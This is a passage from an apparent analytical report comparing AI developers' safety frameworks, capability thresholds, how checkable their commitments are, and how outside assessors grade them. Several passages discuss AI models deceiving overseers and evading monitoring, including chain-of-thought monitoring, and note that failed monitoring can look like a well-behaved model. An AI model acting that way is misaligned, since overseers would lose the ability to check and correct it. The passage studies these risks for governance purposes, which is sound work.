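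Anthropic changed the wording of CB-2, its threshold for new weapons, four months before it released Opus 5.5. The threshold had focused on help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Since 26 May, it has required that a model can substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of the change. Anthropic called this a clarification in one document, but wrote on its policy page that it had revised the threshold to better track the threat it was concerned about.

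The new threshold looks harder to reach, because a model could help a team of experts a great deal without replacing the best of them. In its June system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model was below CB-2, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models and thought that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Placing the model below CB-2 would have been harder to defend under the old wording.

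The dates do not show whether Anthropic already had test results for Mythos 5 when it changed the threshold. If it did, the change resembles the virology company raising its limit after seeing the score. In Anthropic's favour, it published the new text and a marked-up comparison with the old text before releasing the model. The new wording may also describe the danger better, if scarce expertise is what prevents people from developing new weapons.

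For Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) treats CB-1 as reached and CB-2 as not reached. The CB-1 conclusion needed little new evidence because Opus 5.5 was an upgrade to Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had already treated as having CB-1 abilities in July. Treating CB-1 as reached can be a precaution, since it commits Anthropic to the safeguards without claiming that the ability has been proved.

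For CB-2, Anthropic relied mainly on a comparison between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, which it had judged below the threshold three weeks earlier. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across Anthropic's tests and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying. Anthropic concluded that these failures limited how far Opus 5.5 could substitute for scarce human expertise.

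The evidence for Mythos 5.1 came from tests in which people worked with the model or assessed its help, and from automated tests, which for CB-2 included tasks in biological modelling and design. Anthropic then had to judge whether the results showed that the model could replace a rare expert, and it held its conclusion "with some uncertainty". That uncertainty also applies to the decision on Opus 5.5, because similarity to Mythos 5.1 is evidence of safety only if Anthropic was right about Mythos 5.1.

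The comparison would be stronger if Opus 5.5 were clearly the weaker model, but it matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations, so the conclusion depends largely on the weaknesses the two models share. If any one of these is enough to stop a model from replacing an expert, a single remaining weakness supports the conclusion, even if Opus 5.5 improved on the others. If only the combination disqualified Mythos 5.1, improvement on some of them would matter more. Anthropic refers to "several" weaknesses in its summary but doesn't specify whether one alone would be enough.

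Comparing each model with the one before carries another danger, because modest differences can add up until a model crosses the threshold without any single comparison showing a large change. Developers can avoid this by continuing to test each model against the threshold itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, reviewed one model's system card in *Claude Opus 5* and found it reasonable to clear the model because it was about as capable as a Mythos model that had not crossed the threshold. But he disliked that the autonomy tests no longer distinguished between models and that Anthropic was relying on impressions.

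Anthropic's choice of safeguards also depends on a judgement that the two thresholds do not capture. In the model summaries on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports its decisions for the smaller models released soon after Opus 5.5. All the models in the table count as reaching CB-1 but not CB-2.

| Model | Anthropic's view of its ability to help develop new weapons | Biological safeguards |
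|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Below CB-2, with some uncertainty | Broader set |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Modestly different from Mythos 5.1 | Broader set |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Similar to or below Opus 5, well below Opus 5.5 | Narrower set, as for Opus 5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Below Opus 5, well below Opus 5.5 | Narrower set, as for Opus 5 |

The broader safeguards also restrict biology research that could serve good or harmful purposes. All four models have the same classification under CB-1 and CB-2, so the classification can't be why only two of them received the broader set. Anthropic seems to have judged that Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 were close enough to CB-2 to need extra protection. This caution is sensible and makes a mistaken CB-2 decision less dangerous. But it was an important choice about safeguards, and readers have no stated limit between the two thresholds to compare it with.

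Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the external evaluators that helped before the release. The system card's summary cites external findings to support its conclusion on AI research, but not its conclusion on chemical and biological weapons.

Together, the published reasons make the CB-2 decision plausible, but readers could not reach it independently from them, because the crucial step is an expert judgement about which weaknesses disqualify a model.

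### Could an outsider tell that a company broke its promise?

One way to assess a commitment is to ask whether an outsider could tell from the framework and the company's other published documents whether the company had broken it. For this to be possible, the commitment must be worded so that it is clear what would break it, and there must be a published fact to check it against.

Anthropic's first policy required regular evaluations, and in October 2024 the company reported that it had completed the latest ones "3 days later than the 3-month interval". Readers can therefore conclude that it missed its deadline. Without that admission, or at least the dates of the tests, they could not have checked this, even though the policy set a specific interval. Anthropic also described its definition of the interval as ambiguous, so a company could have disputed when the three months began.

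Anthropic responded by extending the interval to six months. It explained that the delay had allowed better elicitation and that a longer interval would prevent rushed tests. That explanation is reasonable, but the episode also fits the worry that penalties for broken promises will encourage vaguer ones. After publicly admitting that it had missed a precise deadline by three days, the company concluded that its policies needed more flexibility, even though the policy was voluntary and it faced no fine.

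OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, contains a more important promise that is much harder to check. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches its High threshold "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". An outsider can find out whether OpenAI classed a model as High and whether it released the model. But OpenAI decides what is sufficient, so releasing the model implies that the company thought it had met the condition. To show a breach, an outsider would need something like an internal memo showing that OpenAI released the model despite concluding that the risks were still too high.

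Readers can only partly check the CB-2 decision. They could have identified a breach if Anthropic had published no finding on Opus 5.5, or had found that the model reached CB-2 and released it without the promised safeguards. But they cannot show a breach merely by disagreeing about whether the model can replace a rare expert.

OpenAI could let outsiders check whether it has followed its clause by stating beforehand who will attack the safeguards, for how long, and how many successful attacks will block the model's release. It would also have to publish the result. Outsiders might still think the limit too lenient.

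## How do the leading developers' frameworks differ?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI plan for similar dangers and describe them in similar words, but their promises differ more. Some say they would stop developing a model they could not make safe, while others promise only not to release it. Anthropic's promise to delay now depends partly on its competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI also have two frameworks each, a better-known one that they treat as their own policy and a less familiar one that they wrote to comply with the law.

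METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve frameworks is the broadest evidence of what developers agree on. METR found that all twelve included safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a process for updating the document. Eleven covered the protection of model weights, and nine specified when or how often the company would test. All seven developers named above had capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment. Of the other five (Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere and Nvidia), only two had thresholds and only two had conditions for halting deployment.

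METR checked whether each element was present, so it counted a firm promise and a heavily qualified one the same. After METR's comparison, Anthropic rewrote its policy, which METR had read in version 2.2, and OpenAI published a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. The table uses the newer texts for both companies. The other rows describe the documents METR compared, which the companies may have revised since.

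| Framework | Risks covered | Form of the thresholds | If safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Known and new chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Descriptions in words; a doubling of AI progress for automated research | Delay in some competitive situations |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (as of December 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Two levels in words, High and Critical | No release at High; safeguards required during development at Critical |
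| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; loss of control | Three tiers in words, except for manipulation | No release |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (as of December 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | "Critical Capability Levels", in words | Conditions for halting release and development |
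| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | Whether AI would "uniquely enable" a described attack | Conditions for halting release and development |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy | Four levels in words, from low to critical | Conditions for halting release and development |
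| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework (as of December 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research | "Critical Capability Thresholds", in words | Conditions for halting release |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (as of December 2025) | Malicious use; loss of control | Mainly numerical | Conditions for halting release |

One of the most important differences, shown in the last column, is whether a company would halt a dangerous model's development or only its release. A company that halts only release can continue training the model and using it internally. This prevents misuse by customers, but someone could still steal the weights, and the model could still cause harm inside the company. Amazon and xAI had conditions for halting release but not development. Meta said it would stop development if a model reached its critical threshold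 and the company could not reduce the risk.

### Which dangers they cover

The frameworks cover different risks, and a company has not committed to test for a risk its framework omits. Meta's framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind's also covered manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. A model that was useless to terrorists but good at evading its developer's monitoring could therefore reach a threshold in Google DeepMind's framework, while Meta had not committed to test for that ability. Meta may since have had to add this risk, because SB 53 also covers models that escape their developer's control.

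The other differences are mostly in how companies label risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, and its newer document adds radiological and nuclear ones. But OpenAI says in the newer document that it mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats, because a nuclear bomb requires classified knowledge and scarce materials, and nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. The two extra categories therefore probably make little difference to how OpenAI tests a model. Companies also put the same danger under different headings. Microsoft treats automated AI research as part of "advanced autonomy", and OpenAI's newer document places self-improvement under loss of control.

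Anthropic describes its plans in two documents, so someone who reads only its current policy might wrongly conclude that it has no plan for some risks. METR listed cyber operations among the risks in version 2.2 of the policy, but none of the four thresholds in version 3.4 concerns cyberattacks, and the weapons thresholds no longer mention radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic covers these risks in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, along with sabotage by AI systems and loss of control.

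### Where they set the thresholds

OpenAI and Microsoft would both class a model as High if it could help a person with a science degree make a known biological weapon. Anthropic would say such a model had reached CB-1, provided the weapon could cause catastrophic damage. These three thresholds describe nearly the same ability, so the different names matter little.

Companies can also use the same name for different levels of risk. OpenAI rates a model's biological capability Critical when the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making a biological weapon without human help. Microsoft's critical level also includes models that make it significantly easier for a low-skilled person to make and use a known weapon. A model that Microsoft calls critical might therefore be only High at OpenAI.

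Some of the definitions depend on what the company compares the model with. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. Both baselines stay fixed as models improve. Meta asks whether frontier AI would "uniquely enable" an attack, a more ambiguous test. If an attacker could get the same help from a rival's model, Meta might say its own model enabled nothing unique, but Meta could also read the phrase as covering frontier AI in general.

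Microsoft's lowest risk level for weapons includes a model that "does not respond" to questions about weapons attacks. A model may not respond because it lacks the knowledge or because its developer trained it to refuse, and someone who gets past that training could still obtain the knowledge. Microsoft had committed to eliciting its models' full capabilities, which should reduce the danger of mistaking a trained refusal for a lack of knowledge, provided its testers also use a version that does not refuse.

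xAI relied more on numbers than most of the others. A numerical limit gives outsiders something to check, as the figure of 60 did in the virology example. But METR found neither a commitment to elicit full capabilities nor a testing schedule in xAI's framework. A score below the limit could therefore reflect weak or outdated testing. xAI also described its thresholds and metrics as ones it "may utilize", so even the numbers were not a clear promise.

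### Anthropic's three documents

Since February 2026, Anthropic has split its voluntary plan into a policy, a Frontier Safety Roadmap and a series of Risk Reports. In version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of other companies' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic's plans for itself can differ greatly from what it recommends for the industry. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 safeguards to more uses of the model. It would also advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats. For the industry, it recommends a stricter standard, under which a developer should make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to get past the safeguards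 or steal the weights. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting this standard alone.

Anthropic reasons that the total risk depends on every developer, so if careful companies paused and careless ones did not, the careless ones would set the pace of development. METR raised the same concern in its 2023 proposal, but addressed it with an emergency exception to a promise to pause. Anthropic has instead dropped the general promise and listed the situations in which it would delay.

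Anthropic promises to delay in two cases. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic cannot yet match them. Neither promise applies when a competitor is close behind and careless, even though Anthropic says it rewrote the policy to prepare for that situation. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

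Commentators disagree about Anthropic's rewrite of its policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow in practice. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on, and describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle. GovAI is right that a commitment protects nobody if the company doesn't follow it. But Anthropic says it cannot yet give much detail in advance about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. A company taking this approach in the virology example would have told readers in March what it was afraid of, but would not have given them the figure of 60.

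The roadmap is more specific. It sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, which Anthropic describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. In February 2026, for example, the company set a goal of finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants combined in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. It gave a target date of 1 January 2027 and said it had "moderate confidence" of success. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October, after building an automated system and comparing it with bounties on its biological weapons filters that ran from April to September.

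Anthropic assesses its own progress on the roadmap, but outsiders can at least see the original goal, the date and the measure of success. Anthropic leaves some details out of the public version to protect its intellectual property and avoid helping attackers. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the complete version.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Unlike system cards, these reports give the company's judgement of the overall risk from its models, taking safeguards into account. Anthropic must also explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk, and report where it departed from the safeguards described in the previous report. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out eight claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The section also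 lists the argument's limitations and includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model.

### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic defines its threshold for automated AI research more precisely than its others, but the threshold is hard to apply. The company will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. It will also consider the threshold met if it observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. It compares this speed with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.

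Because progress compounds, doubling its speed squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). At double speed, one year brings two normal years of progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Anthropic revised this threshold in July because of a hypothetical case that had come up in discussion, in which progress from other sources slows and only AI tools keep the overall pace steady. Progress might be much faster than it would be without the tools, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because the overall pace has not increased. This makes sense for a threshold intended to detect runaway self-improvement, but it also means that a company could come to depend heavily on AI to do its research without crossing the threshold.

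*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in an amended prospectus on 10 November that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true because the system card concerns a single model, while the prospectus concerns where Anthropic expects its research to go.

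But the difference affects what Anthropic has promised to do. Its policy requires an outside review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automated-research threshold. On a literal reading, Anthropic could meet the threshold as a company without having a highly capable model, so it would not have to get the review. Its promises to delay could apply sooner, because the promise about being in the lead covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop".

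In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days before the filing, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On the same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report in the coming weeks on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR and Anthropic, both well informed, could therefore look at much the same evidence and disagree about a threshold that has a worked numerical example. Thresholds that depend on whether a model gives "meaningful" or "significant" help leave even more room for disagreement.

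### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) calls the older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks and says the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. The Frontier Governance Framework serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary that the European Code of Practice calls for.

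Much of the difference between OpenAI's old and new documents is presentation. For biological and chemical weapons, the new document describes Tier 2 and Tier 3 in almost exactly the same words the old one used for High and Critical. Tier 1 covers models that add little to what people can already find, or that give minor help to experts. For cyberattacks, a model reaches Tier 2 if it can, for example, automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Tier 3 if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

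The Preparedness Framework tracks self-improvement, while the new document's loss-of-control tiers also cover whether a model can deceive people and act without permission. At Tier 2, a model has roughly the impact of a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought (the written reasoning it produces as it works). At Tier 3, it outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably determine whether it is evading control.

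This combination could be difficult to use because OpenAI would have to recognise Tier 3 partly from the failure of its own monitoring, and failed monitoring may produce the same results as monitoring a well-behaved model. It is also unclear how OpenAI would classify a model that outperformed every expert but showed no sign of deception. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

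The new document lists manipulation as a risk but sets no tiers for it, although the European Code calls for measurable tiers for every systemic risk a company identifies. OpenAI says its approach is still at an early stage and argues that watching for influence operations after release may work better than testing a model beforehand. This is reasonable for some kinds of manipulation, since much of the harm depends on how many people use a model and for what. But it also means OpenAI has not named any result on manipulation that would stop a release.

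OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework is stronger on unreleased models. It requires OpenAI to have sufficient safeguards while developing a model that reaches Critical, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The newer document, which OpenAI wrote for California, applies to released models and, "in some cases", to internal ones, but it covers internal models only for the risk that they circumvent oversight. An internal model that could design new pathogens would therefore fall under the Preparedness Framework but probably not under the California document.

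### Which framework the law covers

Anthropic made a similar division before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with the law. Anthropic said it would use its compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulations and keep its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

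There are sensible reasons for having two documents. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as threats to human existence, far beyond the minimum in SB 53. A company may also want to promise more than the law requires without risking a fine if it falls short.

The drawback is that the more ambitious promises may be harder to enforce. SB 53 penalises a large developer for not following its own framework. If Anthropic missed the deadline for a Risk Report, or OpenAI developed a Critical model without adequate safeguards, the company could argue that it had broken only a voluntary policy. California might reply that the two documents belong together. OpenAI says they jointly describe its practices, and its new document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it governs releases. The ban on misleading statements could also apply if a company claimed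 to follow a voluntary policy but did not.

Anthropic wrote that SB 53 "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". That is largely true of the promises in its compliance framework, because the company has to publish and justify any material change. Readers depend on Anthropic's promise to publish changes to its voluntary policy.

Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect. In this respect its promise is stricter than SB 53, which gives developers 30 days to publish material changes. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework within the 30 days the law allows.

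### Timing, decisions and outsiders

Anthropic used to set intervals for testing and now sets them mainly for reporting. In 2024, its policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements. Version 3.4 instead calls for Risk Reports every three to six months, with extra analyses when the company releases a significantly more capable model. OpenAI says in its new framework that it runs a set of evaluations before release and has decided in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a new tier. Deciding on the scores first is the right approach, but the framework does not give them, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI later changed them.

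OpenAI will also consider every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating. It makes exceptions, for example when a model's abilities have not materially changed or when it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.

Anthropic makes the more specific promise about internal models. It will publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in use inside the company poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed. SB 53 requires only a confidential summary for the state. But Anthropic's policy sets no deadline for making that determination, so staff may have used the model for some time before the 30 days begin.

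Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and what to do about its models as a result. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the Risk Report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models would pose similar risks anyway. This is a useful check, because a company under commercial pressure can easily persuade itself of that argument.

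OpenAI's new framework does not name the person who makes the final release decision. It requires a written justification for accepting the remaining risk, informed by recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group. The justification must list the foreseeable conditions that would make it invalid. Outsiders could watch for these conditions if they knew them, but OpenAI does not clearly promise to publish them.

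Both companies leave themselves considerable freedom over whether to involve outsiders. OpenAI says it "may" consult external experts. Anthropic has to do so only in the case described above or when the trust requests it, but its rules for choosing reviewers are fairly strict. A reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individual reviewers must not have close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic also promises to commission a third-party check, about once a year, of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewers would check, for instance, whether it published a Risk Report on time, but not whether the report's conclusions were right.

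### Developers that publish little

Mistral and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu had not published a framework at the last count, so there is much less to compare. These companies may test their models for dangerous abilities, but without published thresholds, outsiders can't tell which results would make them hold a model back.

Cohere, a Canadian developer, is one of the twelve companies with a published framework, but METR found that the framework focused on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code. Although these are serious problems for a company that sells AI to businesses, the framework set no threshold for biological weapons.

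The companies without frameworks could start from METR's example drafts, one of which is for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier. METR has also offered to help companies that want to write their own frameworks.

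## How do outside assessors grade the frameworks, and what do the grades measure?

Two nonprofits grade AI developers on how they plan for severe risks, and neither has given any company a high mark. SaferAI, a French risk management organisation, scored only the text of the published frameworks, and its best score was 34 percent. The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to judge companies' wider conduct as well, and its best grade is a C+. Both put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, but they disagree about some of the lower-ranked companies, partly because they assess different things. A high grade from either is weak evidence that a particular model is safe.

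### SaferAI's 65 criteria

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study revised in March 2026, scored the twelve companies that had kept their Seoul promise to publish a framework. The team took its 65 criteria from an earlier proposal that adapts risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation to AI. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

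- risk identification: how the company looks for risks and works out how they could lead to harm
- risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk it will accept, and which thresholds follow from that
- risk treatment: which safeguards it will use, and how it will check that they keep working
- risk governance: who decides, who can challenge the decision, and who audits the process

The team scored twelve companies on 65 criteria and published each of the 780 scores with the passages it relied on, its reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. A company scores 0 on a criterion if its framework does not mention the matter, 25 if it covers it partially, 50 if moderately and 75 if well. The scale also includes 10, 90 and 100. Some criteria count for more than others within each dimension. The table gives the results in percent.

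| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 49 | 41 | 21 | 26 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 35 | 38 | 28 | 32 |
| G42 | 24 | 38 | 24 | 18 | 17 |
| Meta | 21 | 15 | 20 | 27 | 23 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 12 | 27 | 21 | 22 |
| Microsoft | 18 | 25 | 28 | 13 | 7 |
| Amazon | 18 | 21 | 23 | 16 | 11 |
| xAI | 16 | 16 | 5 | 21 | 22 |
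| Nvidia | 16 | 23 | 14 | 11 | 14 |
| Magic | 11 | 10 | 8 | 14 | 12 |
| Naver | 10 | 18 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Cohere | 8 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Median | 18 | 20 | 21 | 17 | 16 |
| Best practices combined | 54 | 75 | 54 | 39 | 47 |

To calculate the last row, the team took the highest score any company earned on each criterion and applied the usual weights. A company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score 54 percent, three times the median, so most developers could promise far more without devising new practices. Some of the leading promises may have been easy to make, because a company with weaker models can promise strict measures knowing that it may not have to carry them out soon. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company outside the five that the team considers most advanced (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta).

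The gap between typical and best practice is widest in governance, where companies could copy risk officers, board committees and internal audits from banks. Most have not done so, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. In analysis and evaluation, the combined best practices score only 39 percent, which suggests that nobody yet has good methods to copy. No company states the risk it will accept as a probability of a given harm, and none scored above 10 percent for setting a numerical limit on how often its safeguards may fail.

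The companies also scored poorly on two commitments that affect what outsiders can learn. Nine of the twelve scored zero for committing to look for kinds of risk they have not already listed, and the other three scored at most 10 percent. All twelve scored zero for promising not to interfere with the findings of external evaluators.

Assessors give lower scores to hedged wording. In August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several of its promises and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and its scores on the relevant criteria fell. Google DeepMind lost marks the next month when it stopped naming its review bodies and referred instead to an "appropriate governance function". Public scoring gives companies a reason to make firm commitments, but probably a weaker one than the reason legal penalties for broken promises give them to hedge.

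### From a sentence to a score

For example, OpenAI scored 53 percent for transparency, one of six parts of the governance dimension. That score is the average of its scores on three equally weighted criteria. The first is whether a company reports its risks publicly. OpenAI scored 75 because it promises in its Preparedness Framework to "release information about our Preparedness Framework results" for major deployments, including what it tested and why it decided to release the model. It scored another 75 for describing its governance structure, including the Safety Advisory Group. It scored only 10 for sharing information with governments and other companies, because it mentions working with them but does not specify what it would share.

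Transparency counts for 5 percent of the governance score, so it contributed 2.7 of OpenAI's 35 governance points. Governance is a quarter of the total score, so transparency contributed about 0.7 of a point to OpenAI's overall 33. If OpenAI had matched Anthropic's 90 for sharing information, its total would have risen by a third of a point.

The treatment dimension has its own criteria on sharing evaluation results, which also make up 1.25 percent of the total. Because these parts together account for only 2.5 percent of the overall score, someone who wants to know how open a company promises to be would need to look them up separately.

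### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The existential safety domain covers plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities. The institute's staff survey the companies and gather evidence from company documents, research, news reports and safety benchmarks. Panellists then give letter grades in the domains they know best, and decide how much each piece of evidence should count. The institute converts the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, averages them within each domain, and then averages the six domain scores.

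For the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute had eight reviewers grade eight companies on 35 indicators, using evidence up to 8 November. For the summer 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Both panels included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Sharon Li. Two reviewers left between the editions, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, joined.

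| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | B to C+ | C+ to B- |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | B to C+ | C+, unchanged |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C+, unchanged | C+ to C |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D to D+ | D+ to C- |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | D+ to F | D-, unchanged |
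| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | D to F | F to D- |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D to D- | D+ to D |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | D to F | F, unchanged |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F | F |

Six of the eight companies that appear in both editions received lower grades for risk assessment in the later one, and the published comments don't fully explain why. Reviewers criticised the lack of uplift trials and of genuinely independent reviews both times, so neither gap can explain the drop. Z.ai's lower grade is especially hard to understand. In December, the institute said it was the only company that let outside evaluators publish their results without censorship. Six months later, it was among the companies that offered "little to no substance to assess".

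Anthropic's framework grade rose even though the company had dropped its general promise to pause, which one reviewer said had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers also praised the framework's detail and its provision for external reviews, and averaging their scores can hide disagreement. The rise may have been tiny, since Anthropic's C+ in December stood for a score of 2.65 and a B- represents 2.7. Letter grades also make small changes in the overall scores look larger. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 and its grade went from C+ to C in the summer edition's table, though the accompanying text still gives it a C+.

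Alibaba Cloud improved in the same domain even though it still had no published framework. The institute attributes part of the improvement to the company's dedicated safety team. A company can therefore receive a D- for safety frameworks without having published one.

### Why the rankings differ

SaferAI scored Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while the institute scored Google DeepMind well above Meta. AI Lab Watch, a third scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their own focus on explicit commitments. Meta's framework describes possible attacks and monitoring after release in more detail, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The other two assessments also count safety research and model cards.

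That explains only part of the difference, because the institute also scored Google DeepMind higher on safety frameworks alone, by 2.45 to 1.62 in December, using SaferAI's own indicators. The rest probably comes from how the assessors weigh the same text. The institute commended Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision for adding manipulation and misalignment, whereas SaferAI marked it down for vaguer thresholds and weaker promises about monitoring.

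SaferAI and the institute both rank Anthropic and OpenAI highest, but this agreement proves less than it would if they had worked more independently. They share indicators, and for the summer edition SaferAI also gave the institute underlying evidence.

Survey answers affect the institute's ranking but not SaferAI's. In December only xAI had answered the survey, and by summer only Meta had. Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The survey can't fully explain these changes, since Meta also updated its framework and reviewers found serious gaps in xAI's testing. But answering the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, where Meta's grade rose from D- to D+ and xAI's fell from C to D.

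Another of those ten is whether a company endorses the institute's own 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it would be safe. A company that is entirely open about its risks could therefore lose credit for disagreeing with the organisation grading it.

Even assessors who read only the frameworks can reach opposite conclusions. METR counted nine frameworks as covering when or how often to test, but SaferAI gave three of them (OpenAI's, Meta's and Amazon's) a zero for evaluation frequency because it was looking for a regular schedule. METR found conditions for halting development in Google DeepMind's framework but not in xAI's. On the same topic, SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 10 percent and gave xAI 50 percent, the joint highest score, for stating that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Shutting down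 a system is different from halting its development, and the two groups seem to disagree about whether a promise to do the first counts as a promise to do the second.

### How much depends on the graders

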